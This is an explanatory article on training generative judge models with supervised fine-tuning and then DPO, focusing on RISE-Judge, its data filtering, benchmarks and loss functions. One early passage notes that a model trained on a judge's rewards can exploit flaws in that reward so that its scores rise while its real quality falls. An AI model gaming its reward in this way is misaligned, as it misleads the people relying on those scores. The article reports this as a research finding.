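# Training generative judge models in two stages: supervised fine-tuning on step-by-step critiques, then preference optimisation on error-detection pairs

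## What is a generative judge, and why train it in two stages?

A generative judge is a language model that reads one or more answers to a question, writes an assessment of them (the critique) and ends with a decision (the verdict). The critique and verdict together make up a judgement. Developers use these judges to compare chatbots and to provide feedback for training other language models. Because of the second use, researchers also call them generative reward models.

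One common way to build a judge has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to reproduce example judgements, usually written by a stronger model. In the second, direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of judgements on the same answers, where one judgement catches the decisive error and the other misses it. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the judge RISE-Judge, gives an unusually explicit account of why the two stages belong together.

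### Why models judge other models

After a language model has learnt to predict text, its developers train it further on feedback about its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the classic method, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and the developers then train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. But human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, and large training runs need more of them than people can make.

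For some tasks, a program can check answers by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running a piece of code. An explanation or a story has no single correct form to check against. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) notes that training on tasks like these often relies on a model that judges answers by written criteria.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for this substitution. GPT-4's choices between chatbot answers matched human choices more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched one another. But GPT-4 also approved wrong answers to basic maths questions, including at least one that it could solve when asked separately. In a test of ten questions, each judged with the two answers in both orders, it made this mistake in 14 of 20 judgements, and in 6 of 20 when prompted to reason step by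 step. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a judge might do better if it writes out its reasoning first.

A judge's errors also carry over to any model trained on its judgements. That model can exploit flaws in its reward during training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes how the model's scores then rise while its quality by a separate measure falls.

### Scalar reward models

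The traditional stand-in for human preference is a scalar reward model, which gives an answer a single number and no explanation. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe the usual construction: take a language model, remove the final layers that produce text, and put in their place a small layer that outputs one score. The training data are pairs of answers in which people marked one as better. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns two scores into a probability:

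$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one and $r$ the score. Only the gap between the scores matters, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. Equal scores amount to a coin flip, and adding ten points to every score changes nothing. The Bradley-Terry loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of this probability:

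$$\mathcal{L}_{BT} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is 0.69 when both answers in a pair have equal scores, 0.05 when the chosen answer is three points ahead, and 3.05 when it is three points behind. Training to reduce this loss therefore raises the scores of the answers people preferred relative to the ones they rejected.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how little such a number reveals. One scalar model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence false, but it still scored 4.47, and a longer sentence with the same mistake scored 4.66. By the formula above, these scores imply a 50.2% chance that the correct answer beats the short false version and a 45.5% chance that it beats the longer one. The scores don't show whether the model missed the error or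 detected it and rewarded length anyway.

### What a written judgement adds, and what it costs

A generative judge keeps the language model's ability to write and uses it to give reasons for its verdicts. In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) hoped this would fix two faults of scalar models. A bare score gives people nothing to check, and a scalar model readily picks up accidental patterns in its data, such as learning to favour length if the preferred answers happen to be longer. Ye and colleagues trained both kinds of model from the same 7-billion-parameter starting point on the same preference data. Their generative judge, Con-J, was more accurate than the scalar model on creative writing (72.4% against 69.4%) and about level with it on mathematics and code. At that point, then, the case for generative judges rested at least as much on their readable reasons as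 on their accuracy.

A generative judge takes much more computation than a scalar model. A scalar model does work equivalent to generating one token (the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step), whereas a judge may write hundreds of tokens before its verdict. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, put the difference at more than a hundredfold and thought it made generative judges much less practical as a source of reward during training. Researchers have since tried them in that role, and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* covers judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters used inside the training loop.

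Judges also differ in whether they pick the better of two answers (pairwise comparison) or mark one answer at a time (single-answer grading). Zheng and colleagues point out that pairwise comparison is hard to scale because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems compared. They add that single marks can miss small differences between answers and may shift when the judge model changes. Many good answers may also share the top mark, and *LLM-as-a-Coach* observes that training then cannot distinguish them.

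Another form, common in mathematics, is step-by-step checking, in which a model rates each step of a solution. Process reward models, which are built for this, assess the reasoning of whoever solved the problem. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from training on critiques, which concerns the judge's own reasoning as it compares answers. RISE-Judge has features of both, since it judges pairs of answers but is trained on instructions to analyse each answer step by step and say where any error lies.

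### A judgement about ravioli

In one example from RISE-Judge's first-stage training data, the user asks for the word "ravioli" to be bolded in the sentence "I had pizza, ravioli and salad for dinner last night." Answer A puts asterisks, which mark bold type, around both "ravioli" and "salad". Answer B puts HTML bold tags around "ravioli" and leaves the rest unchanged.

The critique, written by GPT-4o, rates each answer in turn on clarity, informativeness, logic, relevance and coherence. After the ratings for answer A, it identifies an error, which is that "salad" is also in bold although the user did not ask for that. It criticises answer B for using HTML where plain-text replies normally use asterisks, but notes that this is not a mistake in HTML itself. A short comparison then finds minor faults in both answers but judges B closer to the request because it makes only the one word bold.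 The last line gives the verdict as the letter B in double square brackets, a fixed format that a program can pick out.

Most of this text doesn't affect the decision, because the five ratings for answer A are word for word the same as the five for answer B. The verdict depends on the sentence about "salad". If the judge had missed that point, the only fault it noted would have been B's HTML tags, and an equally orderly critique could easily have ended in a verdict for A.

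### Learning to write judgements

Supervised fine-tuning on such examples uses a simple loss. Yu and colleagues write it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{SFT} = \mathbb{E}_{(inst,\,j)\sim D}\big[-\log P_\theta(j \mid inst)\big]$$

where $inst$ is the instruction with the question and both answers filled in, $j$ is the example judgement (critique and verdict together), $D$ is the training set and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Since a language model writes one token at a time, the term inside the brackets is a sum over tokens:

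$$-\log P_\theta(j \mid inst) = -\sum_t \log P_\theta(j_t \mid inst, j_{<t})$$

At each position the model pays for having given the example's next token a low probability, and training raises that probability.

The sum weights every token equally, so a token in "the response is clear and easy to understand" counts as much as one in the sentence about "salad". The ravioli judgement is well over two hundred words long, and a model can therefore remove much of its loss by learning the template.

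The first open generative judges were trained only by supervised fine-tuning. *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced Auto-J, a 13-billion-parameter model trained to imitate about 4,400 GPT-4 judgements, some on pairs of answers and some on single answers. On a test where the judge could also declare a tie, Auto-J agreed with human labels 54.8% of the time, more often than any other open model in the comparison but less often than GPT-4, at 61.9%. Prometheus 2, another judge from 2024, also relied on supervised fine-tuning.

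Ye and colleagues explained why imitation might not be enough. Two correct judgements from different examples can share nearly all their words but reach opposite conclusions, as when one finds logical errors in answer 1 and prefers answer 2, and the other finds them in answer 2 and prefers answer 1. A model that imitates both may pick up the common phrasing without learning which answer has the errors. A version of Con-J trained only on correct judgements did worse than the full version on every dataset they tried. That controlled comparison is stronger evidence than the low scores of Auto-J and Prometheus 2 in the same paper, since those two also started from older base models.

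### Learning which judgement to prefer

In the DPO stage, each training example instead holds two judgements of the same pair of answers, one chosen and one rejected. Training makes the chosen judgement more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. Phrases that appear in both judgements do little to separate them, so the model learns mainly from the places where they differ. In a good pair, those are the sentence that identifies the error and the verdict that follows from it.

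Con-J, from October 2024, applied DPO directly to a general-purpose chat model. The model sampled several judgements for each question. Those with the correct verdict became the chosen examples, and those with a wrong verdict or none became the rejected ones. RISE-Judge followed in early 2025 as a response to both lines of work. Yu and colleagues argued that imitation teaches a model the manner of judging without giving it accurate knowledge of which answer is better, and that a model with no training as a judge may produce poor judgements to learn from. They therefore combined the two methods. Supervised fine-tuning first teaches the format of stepwise analysis. The resulting model then writes judgements on questions where GPT-4o had failed to judge correctly and consistently, and DPO on these judgements teaches it to identify errors accurately. They describe this as splitting the task into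 "style adaptation and accurate analysis", and credit the split with reducing the training data needed. The 32-billion-parameter RISE-Judge used about 40,000 training examples, while some earlier judges had used 600,000 or more.

One of their test cases illustrates what each stage contributes. The question asks for the remainder when 2004 is divided by 12, which is 0. Answer A claims that 12 goes evenly into 2000, so the remainder is 4. Answer B shows that 2004 is divisible by both 3 and 4, and gives 0. After the first stage alone, the judge wrote a tidy numbered analysis, but accepted the claim about 2000 and chose A. After both stages, it wrote a similarly structured analysis, but noted that 2000 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 8, and chose B.

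The case also shows a gap in the method. Answer A contains the equation 2004 = 12 × 167 + 4, and the fully trained judge called the equation correct, although 12 × 167 is already 2004. The judge still reached the right verdict despite this error in its critique. Yu and colleagues sort their DPO pairs by whether the verdict is correct, so a judgement with this flaw could have entered the training data as a chosen example. Training with a signal that depends only on the verdict is called outcome-only supervision.

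*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how judge training moved from prompting, to supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and then to reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify. But the two-stage recipe is still used. Sun and colleagues chose it for a judge they published in October 2026 because it is efficient and needs less computation.

### How researchers test a judge

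Four test sets recur in this research, and they do not measure quite the same thing.

RewardBench, from Lambert and colleagues, has 2,985 prompts in its four main sections (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning), each with a pair of answers, one known to be better. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the better answer, so guessing yields 50%. By 2025 the best models scored above 95%, and Wang and colleagues argued that the test was no longer informative. They also found superficial clues to the better answer. In the mathematics pairs, for instance, the correct answers present the final result in a different format from the wrong ones.

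RM-Bench, from Liu and colleagues, was designed to be harder. One model writes both answers, the errors can be as small as a single word, and each answer has concise, detailed and formatted versions. The hardest comparisons pair a plain correct answer with a longer or better-formatted wrong one. A leading scalar model of 2024 got 46.6% of these right, below the 50% expected from guessing.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) took difficult questions from existing tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the benchmark kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. This produced 350 pairs of answers, each with one that is objectively correct. Because GPT-4o wrote both answers in a pair, a judge can't use differences in style between models to choose between them.

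HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues' dataset, records human preferences instead. It contains more than 40,000 comparisons, each judged by three to five independent annotators, and covers general, scientific, coding and multilingual requests. People may prefer a response that is less correct. The coding annotators also considered comments and style, and a scalar model trained only on their labels scored just 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding pairs, where only correctness counts.

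One more measure matters for any pairwise judge. Many judges favour whichever answer comes first, or second, regardless of content. The remedy is to judge every pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. Position-consistent accuracy counts a pair as correct only if the judge picks the better answer both times. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025), which calls testing in both orders standard practice, writes it as

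$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{V}(x) = V^*(x) \,\wedge\, \hat{V}(\bar{x}) = V^*(\bar{x})\big]$$

where $P$ is the set of test pairs, $\bar{x}$ is the pair $x$ in reverse order, $\hat{V}$ is the judge's verdict and $V^*$ the true one. JudgeBench adds a rule for judges that may declare ties: a correct verdict in one order and a tie in the other still counts as correct.

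Position-consistent accuracy is stricter than ordinary accuracy. A judge that always picks the first answer scores zero on it, but about 50% on ordinary accuracy if the better answer comes first half the time. A judge that guesses at random each time scores 25% on the stricter measure. Sun and colleagues tested two small models that had not been trained as judges, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on HelpSteer3. The models were nearly equal on ordinary accuracy, at 63.9% and 65.2%, but scored only 45.2% and 53.6% on position-consistent accuracy.

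Judges tend to change their verdict more often on harder pairs when the two answers swap places. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four small judges did so on 17% to 38% of pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and on 32% to 50% of the harder pairs from JudgeBench. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports the same pattern for most of the 16 judges it compares, but two of the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed their verdict less often on JudgeBench.

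## How are the step-by-step critiques for the first stage made?

Preference datasets record which of two answers is better but rarely include the reasons, so a stronger language model, the teacher, usually writes the critiques for supervised fine-tuning. Teachers make mistakes, and their verdicts can change when the order of the answers is swapped. Much of the work in the first stage therefore goes into deciding how to prompt the teacher and which of its judgements to keep.

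### Finding pairs of answers

Yu and colleagues used GPT-4o as the teacher for RISE-Judge and gave it pairs of answers where they already knew which was better. The mathematics pairs draw on PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked each step of model-written solutions as right or wrong. Yu and colleagues joined the steps into complete answers and took other answers from MATH, the dataset that PRM800K's problems come from. Answers from the two sources may look different, so a judge could learn to recognise the source instead of checking the mathematics. To prevent this, they made the better answer equally likely to come from either source.

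The other judging examples come from Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, a collection of answers by people and various language models. Yu and colleagues mainly used four parts: HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback, WildGuardMix (which covers safety) and OffsetBias, where the worse answer looks attractive but contains a serious error.

About one in five training examples is an ordinary question and answer from a private chat dataset, with no judging involved. These examples guard against catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses older abilities as it learns a new task. The public release fits this ratio. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, R-I-S-E's *RISE Judge Datasets* lists 15,900 rows in a first-stage file labelled "20K", close to the 16,000 judging examples that a mix of 20,000 would contain.

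### Varying the instructions

GPT-4o receives each pair of answers inside a judge instruction. In the base version, it must compare the answers impartially on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It must also analyse both answers step by step, identify the position of any error and explain in detail why it is an error. For open-ended questions, where there may be no definite error, it must explain why the worse answer is worse.

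Yu and colleagues didn't use this text as it stands. They had GPT-4o rewrite it, drawing the changes at random with these probabilities:

| Part of the instruction | Options |
|---|---|
| Criteria | unchanged 75%; a fuller description of each 15%; more complex, with an example for each 5%; an entirely new set 5% |
| Layout of the criteria | unchanged 70%; clearer headings and lists 25%; running text 5% |
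| Format of the verdict | unchanged 85%; JSON, a structured data format, 10%; another format that is easy to extract 5% |
| Language | Simplified Chinese 60%; English 40% |

GPT-4o also gives the judge a new role each time, such as "expert reviewer". If the draws are independent, about 45% of the instructions keep the original criteria, layout and verdict format (0.75 × 0.70 × 0.85), and 18% of all instructions keep these and are in English. Much of the variety therefore comes from the language and the role.

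In the ravioli example, the rewrite dropped accuracy from the list of criteria, and the ratings did not distinguish between the two answers. The rewrite kept the instruction to look for errors, and without that instruction the critique might never have mentioned the extra bold word.

This variety is meant to avoid a problem found in earlier judges. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) found that judges fine-tuned on one task with one fixed template had become narrow classifiers. Models with different architectures, once fine-tuned on the same data, agreed with each other much more closely than with GPT-4, apparently because they had learnt the dataset more than the general skill of judging.

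Yu and colleagues tested their judge with one English prompt and two Chinese ones, and its RewardBench score changed little, as they had hoped. But they trained no comparison judge on a fixed template, so the test can't show that the rewriting was responsible. They also got their main result with a detailed Chinese prompt that resembles the training instructions.

### Choosing which judgements to keep

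If GPT-4o's verdict matches the known preference, Yu and colleagues swap the two answers and have it judge the pair again under the same instruction. They include the case in the first stage only if GPT-4o picks the better answer again. This is the same test as position-consistent accuracy, applied to the teacher one pair at a time.

The second judgement removes many lucky guesses, but both checks test only the verdict, so a critique that places the error in the wrong sentence still passes if its final letter is right in both orders.

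Swapping the answers does not expose a judge that favours the longer one, so length needs separate treatment. Yu and colleagues balance the dataset so that the better answer is equally likely to be the longer or the shorter. A judge that always picked the longer answer would then be right only half the time. However, they describe this balance for the dataset as a whole, so length could still help predict the better answer within one type of question.

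The cases that GPT-4o gets wrong, or judges correctly in only one order, can't serve as examples to imitate, because supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in an example, including those of a wrong verdict. Yu and colleagues save these cases for the DPO stage, where a wrong judgement can serve as the rejected response. They call this "difficulty-based data stratification" in the published version.

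As a result, the first stage contains only cases that are easy for GPT-4o, with many well-organised analyses of errors it reliably catches and none of errors it usually misses. This may be enough to teach a format, but it's a poor way to teach a judge to find subtle errors, which is why the recipe needs further training afterwards.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) took a different approach in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. To train a judge called DeepSeek-GRM, they sampled several judgements per question. They discarded the wrong judgements, as well as every question on which all the samples were right, because it was too easy. On some questions the model hardly ever produced a correct judgement, so they also tried telling it which answer was best. This recovered some hard cases, but the model had less need to work out the verdict and sometimes took a shortcut in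 its critique, especially on reasoning tasks.

Some evidence from coding suggests that leaving out hard cases makes training less effective. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on records of attempts to fix software problems. Training only on successful attempts raised the share of problems solved by 2.4 percentage points. Including failed attempts, but excluding their faulty steps from the loss, raised it by 3.7 points. However, a failed repair can contain many sound steps, and it is less clear how much of a critique is worth keeping if it misses the decisive error.

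Strict filters like RISE-Judge's are still used. In *CE-RM* (2026), the teacher model, Qwen3-Max, writes three separate sets of criteria for each question, and a case is kept only if the better answer scores higher under all three. Yu and colleagues did not try a harder mix in their first stage, so their results don't show whether their easy selection helped, hurt or made no difference.

### The training run

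The 32-billion-parameter RISE-Judge starts from Qwen2.5-32B-Base, a model trained to predict text but not yet trained as a chat assistant. The first stage goes through 20,000 examples twice (two epochs), with 128 examples per update, for a total of only about 310 updates. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, rises to 2 × 10⁻⁵ over the first 2% of training and then falls along a cosine curve. Each example, including the instruction, both answers and the judgement, can be at most 4,096 tokens long. For the 7-billion-parameter version, Yu and colleagues doubled the first-stage data to 40,000 examples because they thought a smaller model needed more.

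### Making each step's critique deeper

RISE-Judge's teacher model assesses two complete answers in a single pass. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCritic*, found that models asked to critique a whole solution at once tend to write very little about each step. Often the critique only repeats the step's reasoning and then approves it, which is unlikely to reveal a flaw in that reasoning.

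DeepCritic, a judge model from Yang and colleagues, checks one solution to a mathematics problem at a time. Its verdict is the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if every step is right. To write the critiques used to train it, they took solutions with human step labels from PRM800K and used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the teacher.

The teacher model receives the problem and the full solution but critiques only one step per request. The requests go through the steps in order, up to the first wrong one. Because each step has its own request, the critiques don't need to be short.

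These initial critiques still tended to follow the solution's own logic and often missed errors. Yang and colleagues therefore showed each one to the teacher again and asked for an in-depth critique. The teacher could check the step by a different method or look for flaws in the initial critique. They sampled this second critique 16 times and picked at random from those whose judgement matched the human label. They kept a solution only if every step had a matching critique.

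Finally, the teacher merged the two critiques of each step into one, using two hand-written examples as a guide. It was instructed to make the result read as if someone had written it in one go, with pauses and moments of reflection, and never to mention an "original critique". Each training example consists of the merged critiques, placed end to end, followed by the verdict.

The resulting dataset had about 4,500 examples containing 27,806 step critiques. In 1,303 of these, the in-depth critique corrected a wrong initial judgement. The initial judgement was wrong for 738 of the 23,706 correct steps (3%) and 565 of the 4,100 faulty ones (14%). The corrected cases are valuable because they show a judge revising its judgement for a reason. Each critique stops at the first error, so the 4,100 faulty steps also imply that about nine in ten of the solutions contain an error.

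Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these examples for three epochs (about 210 updates) at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. They allowed up to 16,384 tokens per example, four times RISE-Judge's limit. DeepCritic's second stage is reinforcement learning.

Sampling 16 times lets hard steps into the data that RISE-Judge's filter would probably exclude. But it is also much more forgiving. Suppose the teacher judges some step correctly only one time in ten. If the samples are independent, the chance of at least one correct judgement in 16 is

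$$1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 0.81$$

so the step will usually pass. The human label then guarantees a correct judgement, but the argument for it may be one that the teacher produced by luck.

A critique can look careful and still be wrong, as an example from Yang and colleagues shows. The problem concerns four consecutive positive even numbers, starting with $x$, whose sum is a perfect square, so $4x + 12 = y^2$. A solution claims that $y-2$ and $y+2$ must both be divisible by 4, which Yang and colleagues treat as an error. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without the two-stage training, repeats the claim and approves it. DeepCritic, after both stages, works through the algebra, finds only that $y$ must be even, and rejects the claim as too strong.

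But the claim is true. If $y = 2k$, then $x = k^2 - 3$. Because $x$ is even, $k$ must be odd, so $2k-2$ and $2k+2$ are both multiples of 4. DeepCritic's critique doesn't account for $x$ being even. It includes far more checking than the short critique but still reaches the wrong conclusion, although its verdict would have counted as correct.

### What the student copies

Imitation works well for teaching a judge the form of a judgement, in which it analyses each answer, says where the error is, and ends with a verdict that a program can read. On the question about dividing 2004 by 12, RISE-Judge produced a numbered analysis after only the first stage of training. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size, and CompassJudger-1-32B, another trained judge, wrote less detailed paragraphs.

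The same case shows how a model can learn to report errors without learning to find them. After accepting the wrong answer, the first-stage judge agreed with the right answer that 2004 is divisible by 3 and by 4. But it listed the correct conclusion, that 2004 is divisible by 12, in the part of the format reserved for errors.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*. They made irrelevant changes to answers, such as making the tone more confident, and measured how often a correct verdict became wrong. The rate was 26.9% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and fine-tuning on GPT-4o critiques that addressed such biases lowered it only to 26.4%. They concluded that this stage mainly teaches the output format and some initial patterns of reasoning. However, they used only 100 examples for each kind of bias and a learning rate one-twentieth of RISE-Judge's,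 so a longer run might have achieved more.

The choice of teacher still mattered after identical reinforcement learning. The rate was 10.8% for the model that had started from GPT-4o's critiques, 12.1% with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher and 14.1% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model that had learnt to give verdicts without critiques ended at 14.3%, so Gemini's critiques hardly helped on this measure.

A student model also learns from its teacher's mistakes. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) checked 50 of GPT-4o's critiques by hand and found roughly 20% inaccurate. Filtering by verdict doesn't remove all such errors. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave the teacher the correct solution and kept only critiques with the right verdict, but about a fifth of a sample of 30 were still faulty. Both samples are small, but they suggest that a dataset can have perfect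 verdicts and still contain many bad arguments. Sun and colleagues therefore choose first-stage examples for the quality of the critique as well as the verdict.

Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o identified the first wrong step in only 31.5% of flawed solutions from PRM800K's test set. DeepCritic's teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, did so in 31.0%. RISE-Judge's mathematics pairs come partly from the same dataset, but GPT-4o only had to choose between two answers. That is easier, because a judge can notice a wrong final result without knowing where the error occurred. Some of the critiques used to train RISE-Judge may therefore point to the wrong step and still end in the right verdict.

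Biases may also pass from teacher to student. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a judge trained on one teacher's judgements inherits that teacher's preferences for longer answers, certain positions and the teacher's own writing, but it gives no measurements. RISE-Judge's filters address length and position but not a preference for the teacher's own style. *Preference Leakage* (2025) offers indirect evidence that students pick up a teacher's style. It found that judges related to the teacher usually favoured answers from students trained on the teacher's writing. The effect was strongest for the smallest students, perhaps because they mostly learn repeated surface features such as format.

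Still, a student model can be more consistent than its teacher. *JudgeLM* (2023) trained a 33-billion-parameter judge on GPT-4's judgements, and its verdicts were more consistent than GPT-4's. Filtering may have a similar effect in RISE-Judge. GPT-4o sometimes changes its verdict when the two answers swap places, but in the first stage its student trains only on judgements from pairs where GPT-4o's verdict stayed the same.

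## How are error-detection pairs built and trained on?

The second stage uses the hard cases that Yu and colleagues held back from the first. GPT-4o had produced no reliable judgements of these cases for the model to imitate, so the model from the first stage writes its own judgements and is then trained on pairs of them with DPO.

### Six attempts at each hard case

The model writes six judgements for each instruction at a temperature of 0.9. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token, from always taking the most probable one at 0 to sampling from its own probabilities at 1. At 0.9, the six judgements can raise different points and reach different verdicts. A program compares each verdict with the known preference, then pairs a judgement whose verdict matches (the chosen one) with a judgement whose verdict doesn't (the rejected one).

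A case can only supply a pair if the six attempts include both kinds. If the model picks the better answer with probability $p$ each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of this is

$$1 - p^6 - (1-p)^6$$

which is 97% when $p$ is 0.5 and 47% when $p$ is 0.9 or 0.1. The procedure therefore keeps nearly all the cases on which the model wavers and loses about half of those on which it is usually right or usually wrong.

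In some of the cases where the model wavers, it is guessing. Only two verdicts are possible, so a guess is right half the time, and the critique that precedes a lucky guess becomes a chosen example. No step checks that the chosen critique found the real error, or that the rejected one missed it.

A pair published by Yu and colleagues illustrates both the idea and this weakness. The question is whether a description of three women talking on a brick street, with a dog sitting beside them, implies that the women are talking on a street. Answer A is that it is impossible to tell, because the description does not mention that they are talking. Answer B is "Yes", with a confidence of 95% and no explanation. In the rejected judgement, the judge finds no significant error in A and prefers it for its detail. In the chosen judgement, the judge points out that the description explicitly mentions the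 women talking, and picks B.

Only the later part of the chosen critique provides the contrast needed to teach the model to find the error. Earlier, the chosen judgement contains the false statement that A "correctly" observes that the description does not say the women are talking. The rejected judgement contains almost the same sentence, so training on this pair makes the false statement more probable in one place and less probable in another.

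The 32-billion-parameter RISE-Judge was trained on about 20,000 pairs for two epochs, with 32 pairs per update, or roughly 1,250 updates in total. The learning rate was 10⁻⁶, a twentieth of the peak rate in the first stage. The 7-billion-parameter version used 33,000 pairs.

### The DPO loss

Yu and colleagues use the standard DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = \mathbb{E}_{(inst,\,j_c,\,j_r)\sim D}\left[-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left(\log\frac{P_\theta(j_c \mid inst)}{P_{\theta_0}(j_c \mid inst)} - \log\frac{P_\theta(j_r \mid inst)}{P_{\theta_0}(j_r \mid inst)}\right)\right)\right]$$

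Here $inst$ is the filled-in instruction, as in the first-stage loss, $D$ is the set of pairs, and $j_c$ and $j_r$ are the chosen and rejected judgements. $P_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to a judgement, and $P_{\theta_0}$ is the probability from the reference model, a frozen copy of the judge from the end of the first stage. Each logarithm therefore measures how much a judgement's probability has changed since DPO began. $\beta$ (0.1 for RISE-Judge) scales the difference between the two changes, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley-Terry formula.

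At the start, the model and its reference are identical. Both logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) \approx 0.693$. Suppose that after some training the log-probability of the chosen judgement has risen by 2 nats and that of the rejected one has fallen by 3. (A nat is the unit of natural logarithms. A gain of 2 nats makes a judgement about 7.4 times as probable, and a loss of 3 nats makes it about a twentieth as probable.) The scaled margin is then

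$$0.1 \times \big(2 - (-3)\big) = 0.5$$

and the loss has fallen to $-\log \sigma(0.5) \approx 0.474$. A pair's influence on training also shrinks as its margin grows. It is proportional to $\sigma$ of minus the margin, which has gone from 0.50 to 0.38, so training gradually shifts its effort to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly or narrowly.

Direct preference optimisation uses the Bradley-Terry loss, with $\beta$ times the change in log-probability in place of the score. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, presents this substitution as a way to learn from preferences without reinforcement learning. A judge can therefore be trained without a separate model to score its critiques.

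A margin of 3, which brings the loss down to 0.05, requires a gap of 30 nats when $\beta$ is 0.1 but only 6 nats when it is 0.5. A larger $\beta$ therefore tends to keep the model closer to its reference. In *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried five values between 0.01 and 0.7 when they adapted their general judge, SFR-Judge-8B, to judging answers based on supplied documents. As $\beta$ decreased, the judge got better at the new task, but its general accuracy slowly fell. A value of 0.1 is common for judges. Sun and colleagues use it, as does *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*.

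The formula also shows why shared phrases matter less than in supervised fine-tuning. A judgement's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so if two judgements open with the same words, those words contribute equally to both and cancel out. Both judgements about the women on the street begin by announcing a step-by-step analysis, and that sentence has no effect on the DPO loss. Shared phrases that come after the first difference cancel only approximately, because the text before them differs.

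The training signal includes every difference between the two judgements, whether or not it concerns the error. In the same example, the rejected judgement rates each answer on helpfulness, relevance and other criteria, while the chosen one follows the steps of the argument. The model can't learn from a single pair which of these differences made the verdict right. Over thousands of pairs, differences unrelated to correctness should largely average out if they appear equally often in the chosen and rejected judgements.

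### Why use the model's own judgements?

Yu and colleagues sample both judgements in each pair from the judge itself, rather than asking a stronger model for the missing judgements or pairing GPT-4o's wrong judgements with better ones from elsewhere. The rejected judgements contain mistakes the judge makes, in words it is likely to use, so making them less probable changes what it will write. Because the same model wrote both judgements, there is also no difference in style between two models for it to learn instead of the difference in correctness.

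Researchers call such data on-policy, where "policy" means the model being trained. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses the term for pairs from the current model or a recent version of it. Fully online methods generate new pairs throughout training and usually need a person or an automated system to compare the outputs. Sampling one batch before DPO begins, as Yu and colleagues do, takes less work, but the judgements become less typical of the model as it changes.

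*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) argues on theoretical grounds for sampling from the current model, because a fixed dataset may never contain the responses that matter most for improving it. Experiments outside judging mostly support this. In *3D-Properties* (2024), adding outside material to the pairs made DPO less effective at mathematics. *CroCo* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter multilingual model on pairs written by a different model. The gains were at most 1.7 points and often around zero, whereas training the same model on its own outputs had improved it in 10 of 14 settings.

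The advantage depends on the task, however. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) compared the two kinds of data on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Using the model's own outputs gave win rates 5.7 and 7.0 percentage points higher for mathematics and coding, but 2.9 and 3.3 points lower for creative writing and personal recommendations. Judging resembles mathematics in that a program can check the verdict, but many of the questions a judge sees are open-ended. Yu and colleagues did not compare their pairs with pairs from another model, so the benefit for RISE-Judge is an inference from other work.

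### When both judgements become less probable

DPO's loss depends on the difference between the changes in the two judgements' log-probabilities, so it can fall even when the chosen judgement becomes less probable. Suppose the chosen judgement's log-probability falls by 10 nats and the rejected one's by 15. The difference is again 5 nats, so the scaled margin is again 0.5 and the loss 0.474, but the chosen judgement is now about 22,000 times less probable than when training began.

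In practice, preference optimisation often lowers the probability of the chosen output. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, because the lost probability must go to other outputs. The shift is harmless if those outputs are just as good, but they can also mean the opposite of the chosen output.

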